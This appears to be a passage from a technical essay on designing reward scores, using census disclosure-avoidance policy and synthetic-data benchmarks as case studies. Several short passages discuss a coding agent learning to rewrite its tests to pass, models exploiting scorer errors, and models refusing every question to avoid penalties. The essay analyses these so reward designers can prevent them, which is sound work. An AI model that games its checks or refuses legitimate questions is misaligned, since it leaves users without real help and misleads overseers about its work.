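The method works better than the alternatives, but the experiment doesn't show that Pareto targets are the main reason, because the weighted sums all included CLIP and HPS, whereas the new method dropped them. A weighted sum of only ICT and HP would have been a fairer comparison. Training on HP alone, the most accurate reward model, did slightly better on all four rewards together than any of the weighted sums, so adding poor measures to a good one made the result worse.

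Aiming at Pareto-optimal targets does not guarantee improvement on every measure either. About 17 per cent of the trained model's images beat the original model's on all four rewards, and on CLIP the trained model scored lower than the original more often than it scored higher.

### Disclosure risk as a term or as a limit

A designer can subtract risk from utility, so that higher utility can offset higher risk, or maximise utility among the files whose risk is below a limit. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* reports risk separately from its utility composite, so its results can be used to see which synthesiser would be chosen under each method. The table gives its results for six synthesisers on Canadian census data, where risk is a measure of attribute disclosure. The last three columns show utility minus risk, with risk weighted by 0.5, 1 or 2.

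| Synthesiser | Utility | Risk | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.282 | 0.006 | 0.28 | 0.28 | **0.27** |
| TabSynFlow-VP | 0.640 | 0.207 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| TabSynFlow-OT | 0.704 | 0.249 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| TabSyn | 0.737 | 0.267 | 0.60 | **0.47** | 0.20 |
| TabbyFlow-VP | 0.747 | 0.301 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| TabbyFlow-OT | 0.772 | 0.321 | **0.61** | 0.45 | 0.13 |

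All six are Pareto-optimal, because any gain in utility comes with more risk. Which one scores highest depends on the weight. At a weight of 2 it is TabDDPM, whose risk is low mainly because its data are so poor. TabSynFlow-OT and TabbyFlow-VP do not score highest at any weight, because on a chart of utility against risk each lies below the straight line between its two neighbours. An agency can still select them by setting a limit on risk instead. If it allows a risk of at most 0.25, the best choice is TabSynFlow-OT.

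The main argument for a limit on disclosure is that, under a penalty, enough utility can offset any amount of disclosure. The people exposed are usually not the ones who benefit from better data, and Title 13 makes no exception for very accurate releases. The same problem arises if a coding agent gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests and loses 0.3 for rewriting them. When it can't solve the task honestly, it gets 0.7 for rewriting the tests and 0 for failing honestly, so training will favour rewriting even if a monitor catches it every time. Giving the lowest possible reward to any output with a detected rewrite removes that incentive.

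Limits don't reward reducing risk further once a file has passed. With a limit of 0.35, the agency would choose TabbyFlow-OT, although TabSyn has noticeably lower risk for a small loss of utility. A method can also fail a limit by less than the noise in the risk measurement. TabbyFlow-VP's average risk of 0.3008 would just fail a limit of 0.30, but its risk had a standard deviation of 0.015 across 20 synthetic files.

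A limit on an unsuitable measure can reject harmless files. In *riskutility*, Templ and Thees present a software package that produces both pass/fail reports and risk–utility maps. In one of their examples, 500 synthetic records are drawn at random without using the original data. All 500 fail a k-anonymity test with k set to 5 because the test uses exact ages and few records share the same combination of attributes. A strict limit can also cause a problem in training, because if every output fails, they all get the same reward and the generator has nothing to learn from.

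A standard technique from constrained optimisation avoids that difficulty. The reward is utility − λ × (risk − limit), and the algorithm raises the weight λ when risk is above the limit and lowers it, to a minimum of 0, when risk is below. The designer therefore only has to choose the limit, and the algorithm adjusts λ to enforce it. The algorithm can still have trouble converging on a solution like TabSynFlow-OT, which no fixed λ would select, and may alternate between neighbouring solutions instead.

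For disclosure, the case for a limit is stronger, since an agency can defend a maximum risk more easily than a rate for trading respondents' privacy against accuracy. It can still subtract a penalty for any risk below the limit. The limit should apply to each risk measure separately. Thees and colleagues advise against setting a limit on average risk, because few risk measures have agreed thresholds and averaging makes them harder to interpret. An average can also hide a single severe leak, just as A's arithmetic mean hid its failure on small groups.

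## Deciding how much accuracy to trade for protection

An agency that limits disclosure risk still has to choose the limit, and it can't determine that by measurement. In the Canadian census comparison, TabSyn came first when risk and utility had equal weight, and TabDDPM came first when risk had twice the weight. The scores don't show which weighting is right. Converting everything into money doesn't remove the choice, since someone then has to put a price on revealing a same-sex marriage and weigh it against a town's gain from receiving the right grant.

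At a statisticians' conference in August 2026, Michael Hawes of the US Census Bureau called balancing accuracy and protection "inherently a policy decision", as Hart reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026). Hart, who runs the non-profit Data Foundation, complained from the audience that Bureau staff had long presented one such decision, the value of ε in differential privacy, as a technical matter. The Bureau published its settings for the 2020 census and the trial versions that led to them, which show how it made that decision.

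### The TopDown algorithm

The Bureau's first detailed release from the 2020 census was the redistricting file, which states use to redraw electoral districts. It protected this file with a differentially private procedure called TopDown, described by Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*. In outline, the procedure has five steps:

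1. Tally the original records into tables at eight geographic levels, from the nation down to the census block.
2. Add random noise to the counts.
3. Find a national table that fits the noisy counts closely and obeys certain rules, such as having no negative numbers.
4. Do the same for the next level down, with the extra rule that its tables must add up to the one above, and continue to the blocks.
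5. Write one record for each person and each housing unit in the finished block tables, and calculate the published statistics from those records.

*Census TopDown* (2022) calls the resulting records a "synthetic" dataset. The 2020 redistricting statistics are therefore counts of artificial people.

The amount of noise depends on the *privacy-loss budget*, which the Bureau divides among tables and geographic levels. The Bureau measures this budget in ρ, a quantity that plays a similar role to ε and adds up across tables. Changing one person's answers typically lowers one count in a table by one and raises another by one. In that case, a table that gets a share ρᵢ of the budget needs noise with a variance of 1/ρᵢ. The total for the redistricting file was 2.63. A table with a tenth of this total gets noise with a standard deviation of about 2, and a table with a hundredth gets about 6. With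 the total fixed, the Bureau can make one table more accurate only by adding more noise to another.

The Census Bureau added no noise to some 2020 census totals. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021), a handbook for users, lists these as the population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number of occupied group quarters of each type, such as prisons and nursing homes, in each block. The Bureau chose these totals as a matter of policy and left them out of the privacy accounting. Keeping them exact would be like giving their accuracy unlimited weight in a composite score.

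The Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee set the budget and decided how to divide it. This partly answers Hart's complaint, since TopDown's designers wrote that policymakers should make the choice. According to Abowd and colleagues, designers usually seek the most accuracy for a given privacy loss, but the committee generally sought the smallest privacy loss that met a minimum standard of accuracy. Under that arrangement, each new accuracy requirement can reduce protection.

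### How the budget grew

The Bureau calls the trial versions it made from the 2010 census records *demonstration data*. Users could compare them with the 2010 statistics they already had. The table shows how the budget changed. The last column gives e^ε for the person records, an upper limit on how many times more likely any result can become if one person's answers change.

| Version | ε, people | ε, housing | Total ε | Limit for people |
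|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration files, 2019–2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 55 |
| Demonstration file, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 30,000 |
| Final settings, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 28 million |

When converting ρ to ε for the public, the Bureau also allowed a probability of up to 1 in 10 billion that the stated limit would not hold.

The Census Bureau deliberately used a low privacy-loss budget for its early demonstration files. Its *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) explains that staff kept the budget roughly constant so that users could see the effect of improvements to the algorithm itself. After more than 600 experimental runs, the committee raised the budget to meet accuracy targets for redistricting.

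The Census Bureau's main accuracy target, according to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*, applied to the largest racial or ethnic group in any area with at least 500 people. The group's published share of the population had to be within 5 percentage points of its share in the original data at least 95 per cent of the time. Such shares matter in disputes over whether a district map is fair to minority voters. States could not draw the new districts until they had the data, so the Bureau tested the algorithm on existing areas such as counties and towns.

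The target leaves a lot out. Suppose a town has 600 residents, 24 of whom belong to a small ethnic group. If the algorithm moved all 24 into the largest group, that group's share would rise by 4 points, and the town would still meet the target. The number of children or empty homes could also be wrong without affecting whether the town meets the target.

The April 2021 file met the redistricting targets. The noise caused an average error of 5 people in a county's total population. The Census Bureau estimated that ordinary census mistakes, such as missing people or counting them twice, had made the 2010 county totals uncertain by an average of 960 people. For blocks, the noise caused an average error of 3 people, compared with an uncertainty of 6 from ordinary mistakes.

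### What users found outside the targets

Users still found serious problems in the April file. In June, the Census Bureau (2021) listed five complaints and what it had done about each.

| What users reported | What the Bureau changed |
|---|---|
| Data for tribal areas had become less accurate | Geographic hierarchy |
| Errors depended on an area's size and diversity | Settings for adjusting the noisy counts |
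| Race and ethnicity needed more accuracy | Larger budget |
| Towns and census tracts needed more accuracy | Geographic hierarchy and larger budget |
| Occupancy rates needed more accuracy | Larger budget for housing |

Tribal areas and many towns do not fit neatly into the hierarchy of counties, tracts and blocks, so their counts have to be added up from smaller pieces, each with its own noise. If 25 blocks have independent noise with a standard deviation of 6, the noise in their total has a standard deviation of 30. If the algorithm measures a county's total directly, with the same share of the privacy budget, the noise has a standard deviation of only 6. Adjusting the noisy counts reduces this difference, and so does rearranging the hierarchy so that an area needs fewer pieces.

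The rule against negative counts can cause bias. Suppose nobody in a block belongs to a certain group, and the noise is equally likely to be −3 or +3. The rule turns −3 into 0, so the average published count is 1.5. Across thousands of blocks, this adds many people to groups that are absent or rare. Because the total population of the larger area is fixed, the algorithm must remove the same number of people from larger counts.

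A better hierarchy or adjustment method can improve the risk–utility frontier by making the data more accurate at the same privacy loss, while a larger privacy-loss budget (ε) increases accuracy by reducing protection. The Bureau used both approaches, and raised ε from 12.2 to 19.61. Most of the increase went to total population and to race by ethnicity, for block groups (clusters of neighbouring blocks) and larger areas.

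None of the five complaints asked for more protection. People can find errors in their statistics and write to the Bureau, but they will seldom know if their answers are at risk of exposure. The committee did refuse one request, from users who wanted nearly perfect data for individual blocks. The Bureau replied that this would make a working protection system impossible. Its handbook tells users to combine blocks before analysing them. It also warns that a block may appear to have more occupied homes than people, because noise is added to the population and housing tables separately.

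According to News Center Maine, the demographer Steven Ruggles, who had also criticised the Bureau's reconstruction experiment, said that such a high ε would not offer much privacy protection and that the inventors of differential privacy would consider it pointless. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) says more cautiously that the protection achieved at such values is hard to know. *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private* (Su, Su and Wang, 2024) found that between 8.50 and 13.76 per cent of the budget at each geographic level was unused, so the guarantee was somewhat stronger than the Bureau had stated. That improvement is too small to answer Ruggles's objection, which concerned a limit in the millions.

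### Order 216-26

The Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, issued its ban on noise, Order 216-26, on 4 June 2026. The ban also covers the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which publishes the national economic accounts. The department calls the banned methods *noise infusion*, which it defines as adding random values to certain entries in a dataset. The agencies must instead prefer coarsening, which includes rounding, grouping and publishing ranges. They may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness. Each product also needs a legal review before publication.

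The order does not mention synthetic data. The Census Bureau's August 2026 explanation, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, counts both synthetic data and record swapping as noise infusion. According to Hart, the rules of the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board allow staff to use synthetic data to fill in missing answers, model small areas, run simulations and help outside researchers develop code. The rules forbid using synthesis as the final protection for a published product, for example by replacing sensitive values in the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual household survey.

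The ban does not cover every random method. With probabilistic rounding to multiples of 5, for example, a count of 13 becomes 15 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, so the rounded count is correct on average. The Bureau treats this as coarsening and can use it if the policy committee approves it for a particular product, but not for the 2030 census.

Several kinds of work are exempt:

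- Existing publications, including the 2020 census, remain available as they are.
- The agencies can exchange data with each other and with the Bureau of Labor Statistics.
- Products that other agencies pay for are exempt if they use no data protected by the two agencies' own confidentiality laws.
- Outside researchers at secure federal data centres can use other methods, as can Bureau employees who publish papers with a disclaimer that the views are their own.
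- The SIPP Synthetic Beta, the research file with more than 600 variables, is exempt along with its validation process, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?*.
- Some job statistics built from state unemployment insurance records can keep their noise for now, because agreements with 12 states require it.

### Effects so far

The order's first visible effect was to delay the 2025 American Community Survey estimates. On 4 August, the Census Bureau (2026) said it had not settled a release date because it was looking for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, urged the Secretary of Commerce to resolve the problem. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) reports that the Bureau published the estimates on 29 October and that they were the survey's first under the new policy.

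These estimates were a fairly easy case. The main tables cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, and the supplemental tables only those with at least 20,000 (Census Bureau, 2026). Small places depend on the five-year estimates, which pool five years of survey answers. When the October date was announced, the release schedule still listed the five-year estimates and the one-year file of individual records as "TBD" (Census State Data Centers, 2026). The five-year estimates will change gradually. The 2025 edition will combine four years of data protected by the old methods with one year protected under the order, and the 2029 edition will be the first without any of the old noise.

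Planning for the 2030 census has changed more. The Census Bureau had been considering ten approaches to protecting block populations. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* includes swapping and synthetic data among them. The Bureau now plans to publish new demonstration data in 2027. At the August conference, officials warned that the last redistricting file without noise was from 1980. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, report that this file had less detail on race, no counts of the voting-age population, and block data for only some areas. They also cite leaked plans that use the order to justify removing questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 census form. NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) notes that another administration could revoke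 the order before the 2030 census.

BEA's experience has been more favourable. It was about to adopt noise infusion for survey data on companies, but switched to grouping and rounding because of the order. BEA says this lets it publish more data while protecting the companies. In its statement, BEA does not compare the result with what noise infusion would have allowed.

### The arguments for and against the order

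Supporters argue that the public should be able to trust that a published number is what the agency found. A rounded or grouped figure is less detailed but still true, and readers can see that detail is missing. Noise is harder to explain, and readers can't tell how much it has changed a particular count. Officials at the August conference also defended the order as a policy choice that put accuracy first.

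The case is weaker if accuracy means closeness to the original value. Rounding to the nearest ten changes a count by 2.5 on average if all final digits are equally common, while normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 changes it by 1.6 on average. However, rounding never changes a count by more than 5, which the noise does about 1 per cent of the time. This comparison ignores how much protection each method gives, but it shows why *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from the data users' association APDU, disputes the claim that the order will make data more accurate.

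Suppression also protects less than it seems to. Suppose a county has 12 farms, of which 7 are small, 4 medium and 1 large. If the agency withholds only the number of large farms, anyone can recover it by subtracting the other two numbers from 12. If it also withholds the number of medium farms, someone who knows that there are 4 can still work out the number of large ones. Abowd and colleagues criticise suppression because one new fact can undo much of the protection. Differential privacy also weakens as agencies release more statistics, but the agencies can calculate by how much.

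Critics expect the greatest losses in rural areas and small communities. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 residents, and APDU warns that even county data could be difficult to publish. Critics also object that the order took effect immediately, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' technical judgement (Georgetown CCF, *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research*, 2026).

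The policy and technical questions are hard to separate here. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026), which takes no position on whether the order should stand, argues that officials can legitimately decide how much alteration of published values is acceptable. It adds that moving away from noise doesn't remove the trade-off, because data are then published for larger areas and some tables are withheld. Bureau leaders agree that the trade-off remains. They say their interpretation of the confidentiality law has not changed, so the data must lose detail or accuracy in some other way.

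Anything the Bureau can publish under the order, it could also have published before. So for any fixed measures of risk and utility, banning a method outright cannot improve the best available choices and may remove some of them. A supporter of the ban can reply that the Bureau had been choosing badly, or that the usual measures of utility omit the value of unaltered numbers. The second reply has some force, because people need to trust and understand official statistics. But a ban gives that benefit unlimited weight, even where a little noise would let the Bureau publish data for a small county that it would otherwise withhold.

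### Who should set reward weights

Reward designers make the same kind of choice when they set a penalty for disclosure or decide how much to reward rare cases. An engineer might try several weights and keep the one with the best benchmark score. This choice also determines how much harm to some people is acceptable in exchange for a benefit to others, although it can look like routine tuning. It would be better for engineers to work out the effects of each weight and for someone accountable for those effects to choose.

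The Census Bureau's demonstration data suggest a practical way to choose how much accuracy to trade for protection. In April 2021, the Bureau released one file with the new privacy-loss budget and another with the old one, so users could see how much accuracy the extra privacy loss added. A developer could train small models whose rewards give protection different weights, and let the people affected compare their outputs. The comparison should include people who might be harmed without noticing. Users will complain if a model refuses a reasonable request, but if it reveals someone's medical record to a stranger, that person may never find out.

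Developers should also publish the reward weights. The Bureau had to keep its swapping methods secret because the details would have helped attackers, but it could publish TopDown's code and settings without weakening the privacy guarantee. Ruggles could then criticise the final ε, and Su and colleagues could calculate how much of the privacy budget was unused. Reward weights are similar in that training responds to them whether or not they are public. Publishing them lets outsiders question the choice before its effects are obvious.

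A rule that forbids one kind of output can encourage other unhelpful ones. If a developer stops a language model from giving estimates because some are wrong, the model can instead give vaguer answers, which is a form of coarsening, or refuse to answer, which is a form of suppression. A reward that penalises only false statements gives a perfect score to a model that refuses every question. The developer therefore also has to penalise vagueness and unnecessary refusals, and decide how many of them to accept to avoid one false answer.

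## Testing the score before training, and holding checks back

Once a designer has chosen measures and weights, they should check that the score falls when the output gets worse. The simplest way is to take data they know to be good, damage it in a known way and score it again. If the score stays the same, training won't discourage that kind of damage, and if the score rises, training will encourage it.

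A score can pass every such test and still miss faults that nobody thought to test for. The designer therefore also needs to keep some checks out of the model's development and use them only to judge the finished model, so that it has no chance to fit them.

### Damaging health records

*OmniSynth* (Zhu, Doremus and colleagues, 2026) presents and tests a software package that scores synthetic health data. The paper lists four earlier packages whose developers had not tested them. The OmniSynth package gives separate scores for resemblance to the original data, patterns of missing values, usefulness for prediction, and privacy.

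The researchers started from an exact copy of the original records, which should get the best possible score for resemblance and the worst for privacy. They then damaged it in several ways:

- They added low or moderate random noise, either to all the variables or only to the numerical ones.
- They created a false correlation between two variables.
- They deleted 10, 20 or 30 per cent of values at random, or deleted values in a pattern that depended on the data.
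- They made changes meant to break the link between records and people, such as shuffling each column separately.

They repeated each kind of damage 100 times at three sample sizes, using a diabetes dataset with 768 records and a larger one of emergency department visits. The total resemblance score fell as the noise increased, in both datasets and at every sample size. The missing-values score also fell as they deleted more values.

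The individual measures did less well. One of the four resemblance measures compares the correlations between all pairs of variables, but it hardly changed when the researchers added the false correlation, the test designed for it. This is probably because it averages over every pair. Nine variables make 36 pairs, so if one correlation changes by 0.5 and the others stay the same, the average changes by only 0.014. Checking only that the total falls as noise increases would not reveal this weakness.

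The privacy results were worse. Adding noise to a copy of someone's record should make it less revealing, but only two of the seven privacy measures responded to increasing noise, and the combined privacy score went down. Both measures depend on how easy it is to tell synthetic records from original ones. Noise makes this easier, and the package seems to treat that as greater risk, which would explain the drop. One of the two is called a membership inference measure, although it doesn't compare people whose records the synthesiser used with people whose records it didn't. A synthesiser rewarded for this privacy score could increase its reward by staying closer to real people's records.

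The same damage also lowered the scores by different amounts in the two datasets. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores only to compare files made from the same original data. A pass mark set on one dataset may be too strict or too lenient on another.

### Damaging test conversations for AI agents

Companies often test AI agents on recorded conversations in which an agent uses software tools to carry out a user's requests. When real conversations are private or scarce, they increasingly use synthetic ones. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) describes measures of the synthetic data's validity (whether the tool calls and answers do what the user asked), resemblance to real conversations, and diversity.

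The validity measure worked as intended. As the researchers replaced a larger share of the tool calls and answers with wrong ones, the share that a language model judged valid fell by about the same amount.

In another test, they filled part of the dataset with copies of a single conversation. The table shows results for two benchmarks, comparing agents' final answers in T1 and users' instructions in BFCL. Precision is the share of synthetic items that are close to a real one, and recall is the share of real items that are close to a synthetic one. The Vendi score is roughly the number of clearly different items in the dataset.

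| Share filled with one conversation | T1 precision | T1 recall | BFCL precision | BFCL recall | BFCL Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 22.1 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 8.1 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

Precision stayed high because every copy is realistic. Recall detected the problem on T1, but on BFCL it was 0.95 when one conversation filled 90 per cent of the file, higher than with no duplication. The other 20 conversations were apparently varied enough to be close to nearly all the real ones. The Vendi score fell at each step in the table.

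Another measure checks whether three agents rank in the same order on synthetic and real data. On T1, it gave a perfect result for a file of one conversation repeated 225 times. Three agents can finish in only six orders, so even a useless file has a fair chance of producing the right one.

The researchers also masked words in the T1 conversations and had a language model fill the gaps. With 90 per cent of words masked, the precision of the final answers dropped from 1 to 0.24, but the Vendi score for the instructions rose from 9.8 to 25.0. A reward for diversity alone would therefore favour the damaged conversations. A second diversity measure, based on how evenly the conversations cover different cities and types of attraction, fell from 4.3 to 2.5, because the subject matter had become less varied even though the wording had become more so. The combined diversity score rose, which hid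 this fall. Wang, Maddi and colleagues warn that averaging their measures is not necessarily the most meaningful way to combine them.

### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Measures also give conflicting results on files that nobody has damaged on purpose. In *A Multifaceted Benchmarking of Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Models* (Yan et al., 2022), only two of the 45 pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.85. *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning* (Han, Lu et al., 2026) compared the output of several generators on 14 datasets, training an XGBoost predictor on each synthetic file and testing it on real data. The predictor's performance had a correlation of only 0.48 with single-column similarity, and below 0.6 with each of three other resemblance measures. Scores from different kinds of predictor were much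 more closely correlated with one another.

These disagreements can change which method looks best, so anyone could choose the measure that supports the conclusion they want. Chapelle and Sedki (2026), in *Sequential versus fully conditional specification for tree-based synthesis of health data*, tested synthesisers built from decision trees on six medical datasets. Among those that generate one variable at a time, the versions that combined many trees had higher utility than single trees when measured by a discriminator, but single trees did best on the accuracy of single-variable distributions. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar conflict for a filter applied to synthetic records. A strict setting better preserved which variables had the strongest relationships, while a looser one better preserved the exact correlations.

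Yan and colleagues take weak correlations as a sign that the measures complement each other, while Han and colleagues conclude that resemblance measures are a poor guide to practical quality. A correlation can't settle this, since two measures may differ because they measure different qualities or because one is faulty. Damage tests help because the designer knows which file is worse and in what way.

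### Repeating published studies

The tests so far use faults and statistics chosen by the people who developed the measures. Researchers at the University of Manchester instead asked whether published studies would have reached the same conclusions with protected data. *A Case Study of the Impact of Statistical Disclosure Control* (Elliot and Purdam, 2003) describes the experiment in detail, and Purdam and Elliot (2007) later published it as a journal article.

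They used a publicly available 2 per cent sample of individual records from the 1991 British census. They picked studies from the literature and a survey of users to cover a good range of variables and methods. They then prepared four versions of the data: one with some values suppressed, one with categories changed at random with set probabilities, one with both protections, and an unaltered control to show whether a study could be repeated at all.

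The original authors were supposed to rerun their own analyses on each version and rate the effect on their conclusions. Many found this too much work, so the researchers reran those studies themselves. They managed to repeat ten of the 23 studies whose authors had answered an earlier questionnaire. Many of the others lacked a clear enough description of their procedure or were too complex to interpret without the author.

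Taub, Elliot and Sakshaug (2020), in *The Impact of Synthetic Data Generation on Data Utility*, repeated nine of the ten studies on synthetic data made with decision trees. The nine studies contained 28 separate tables, charts and models. The researchers rated an effect as moderate if it changed the emphasis of the findings, and as severe if it changed the findings themselves.

| Version of the data | Conclusions unaffected | Moderately affected | Severely affected |
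|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered control | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppression | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Random category changes | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Suppression and random changes | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Synthetic, one copy | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Synthetic, ten copies combined | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Only one study in nine was unaffected by synthesis. This does not show that suppression is the better method, because nobody had adjusted the versions to carry the same disclosure risk. The synthesis was also fairly crude. It used the software's default settings, and to save computing time the researchers split the data into 100 parts of about 11,000 people and synthesised each part separately. Each part had few members of any small ethnic group, and many of the studies were about such groups.

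The usual numerical measures did not predict which conclusions would survive. Taub and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between their ratings and either confidence interval overlap or the ratio of estimates, which works like the ratio of counts. Each comparison included only 17 to 24 tables and models, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But in a study of Bangladeshis in Britain, the average ratio was fairly high, at 0.79, and the effect on the study was still severe, because the synthetic data reproduced the patterns for many other ethnic groups but not for Bangladeshis.

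Another table kept its conclusions with an average overlap of only 0.23, while a table about cycling to work in Leicester lost its conclusions with an overlap of 0.60. The lost finding, that 4 per cent of Black residents cycled to work, was based on two people. Taub and colleagues say that losing a finding like this is no cause for concern. An agency should arguably prefer to lose it, since reproducing it could reveal something about those two people. Repeating a published study therefore requires judging whether its result was sound. Taub and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are also subjective.

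### Why outsiders' analyses make a harder test

Producers tend to test the relationships they had in mind when they built the synthesiser, which can inflate the scores, as in the 1901 Scottish census example. They also see the test results as they work. If they keep changing the settings until 20 chosen statistics look right, those statistics will be more accurate than the rest of the file, even if nobody meant to cheat.

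Outside researchers combine and select data in ways the producer is unlikely to anticipate. One marketing study in the Manchester experiment looked at employed heads of household who were at least 55 and owned their home, about 1.5 per cent of the population. Another examined whether speaking Welsh affected unemployment in Wales. A synthesiser is unlikely to get many such results right unless it has captured the underlying relationships.

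This advantage lasts only while the analyses are kept out of development. If a developer adjusts a synthesiser until its data reproduces the results of the nine Manchester studies, those results become like any other statistics the producer chose, even though they were published in journals.

### Holding back records as well as analyses

Holding back an analysis does not detect copying, because an exact copy of the original file would also pass that test. To detect memorisation, the agency has to withhold some records from the synthesiser and test on those, which Khan and colleagues did not do.

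Holding back records is not enough by itself either. If a producer tunes a synthesiser to get one regression right, that regression will probably also look right on new people from the same population. The most demanding check is an analysis that the producer did not choose, run on the held-back records.

Holding back records for testing leaves the synthesiser less data to learn from. Han and colleagues used half of each dataset for testing, which left as few as 259 records for training. An agency could refit the synthesiser on all the records after the check, but it would then have tested the method, not the exact file it releases. It would need to repeat the disclosure tests on the final file.

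### How a check wears out

A check becomes less informative each time someone uses it to choose a model, because the winner's score includes some luck. Han and colleagues saved several versions of each competing generator during training and reported the one with the best average of its XGBoost score and a privacy score. They then used both scores in their comparison, which makes the competitors look slightly better than they are. The results for other kinds of predictor are less inflated, but they correlate so strongly with the XGBoost results that some of the luck probably carries over.

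This gets worse when someone builds on earlier results. Suppose a check consists of 1,000 yes/no questions, and a developer submits 101 sets of random guesses and sees each set's score. The best set will score about 54 per cent. The developer could instead reverse every set that scored below 50 per cent, then answer each question by majority vote across the 101 sets. This scores about 60 per cent on the check but still only 50 per cent on new questions, because the developer has learned only about the answers to this check. Reporting only whether each set scored above 50 per cent would not have prevented this, because the method uses no other information.

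Real developers are not trying to do this, and models tested on the same records make many of the same mistakes, so choosing among them usually inflates scores less. But a training algorithm that uses a check as its reward runs it far more often than any developer would, so a high score on that check after training is weak evidence of quality.

### A procedure for reward designers

1. **Collect good outputs and damage them.** Introduce one fault at a time, at several strengths. For a coding agent, the designer could take working programs and remove their error handling, make them handle only the tested inputs, or rewrite the tests. The examples should include any cheats the designer can think of, such as exact copies and repeated answers.
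2. **Score every version with every measure.** The relevant measure should fall as the damage increases, by more than it varies among undamaged outputs. The designer should then check the combined reward in the same way, and repair or remove any measure that fails.
3. **Divide the remaining checks into three sets before training.** Use the first as the reward, the second to choose between models and settings, and the third for a final judgement. Each set should have its own tasks or records. The third should also use different kinds of measure, preferably analyses or tasks chosen by people outside the project.
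4. **Decide in advance what counts as failure.** The designer should write down the pass mark for the final set, and keep a count of how often anyone consults the second set. After heavy use, the second set needs new material.
5. **Open the final set once.** If the model fails and the developers change it in response, the final set has become part of development. They need a new one before they can make the same claim about the revised model.

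## What happens when a model is trained against the score

Damage tests cover only the faults the designer thought of. During training, the model produces far more kinds of output than any designer could list, and the score can rise in four ways without the output getting better overall.

| Problem | What happens | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | The output gets better at what the score measures and worse at what it omits | The reward rises while a measure outside it falls |
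| Narrowing | The model repeats a few high-scoring kinds of output | Single outputs look good, but variety falls |
| Scorer error | The model moves to unusual outputs that the scorer overrates | People, or a second scorer, disagree with the reward more than they did before training |
| Luck | The developer keeps the best of many candidates, partly because of a chance error in its favour | The score drops on fresh test data |

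Luck does the least harm, since the chosen candidate is usually overrated but no worse than the others. The other three can leave a model worse than it was before training, and they often occur together.

### The NIST challenges

Between 2018 and 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran public competitions in making synthetic data under differential privacy. NIST published the scoring rule, and skilled teams competed for prize money by trying to maximise their scores. Two statisticians later scored the same entries on measures the teams had not known about.

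*Challenge Design and Lessons Learned from the 2018 Differential Privacy Challenges* (Ridgeway, Theofanos and colleagues, 2021) describes the main competition, which had three matches and ended in May 2019. Each team received practice data and the scoring code, and could post synthetic files to a public leaderboard. For the final scores, the organisers ran the teams' programs on data the teams had never seen. The first two matches used records of calls to the San Francisco Fire Department, with 32 columns. The third used 1940 census records, with 98 columns. The teams practised on data from Colorado, and the organisers tested their programs on data from Arizona and Vermont.

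Experts also checked each finalist's code and privacy proof, and only six of the nine finalists in the second match passed. Without such a check, a team could win by submitting the real data, which would have earned a perfect score on the practice leaderboard (McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon, 2021, *Winning the NIST Contest*).

The first match used a single measure, the *k-marginal score*, with k set to 3. A marginal is a table that counts the records with each combination of values in a few columns. The calculation has five steps:

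1. Pick three columns at random, such as sex, age and city.
2. Divide any numerical column into ranges.
3. Find the share of records in each cell of the three-column table, in the original file and in the synthetic one.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the shares. The total, s, lies between 0 and 2.
5. Calculate 1,000,000 × (1 − s/2), and average the results over many random choices of columns.

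Suppose a table has three occupied cells, with 30, 50 and 20 per cent of the original records and 40, 45 and 15 per cent of the synthetic ones. Then s is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2, and the score is 900,000. The 98 columns give 152,096 possible sets of three, and teams did not know which sets the organisers would draw.

A synthetic file can get a perfect score even if it differs from the original data, although Ridgeway and colleagues write that only the original could. For example, suppose the original has 16 records with four yes/no columns, the number of yeses in each record is always even, and each of the eight possible combinations appears twice. A synthetic file that contains all 16 combinations of yes and no once has exactly the same counts in every three-column table. It gets a perfect score, although half of its records could never occur in the original data.

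The second match added a measure that covers more columns at once. Each test picks about a third of the columns and a random set of acceptable values for each, then compares the shares of original and synthetic records that meet all the conditions. The score depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares:

score = 1 − (root mean square of ln(synthetic share/original share))/ln 1,000

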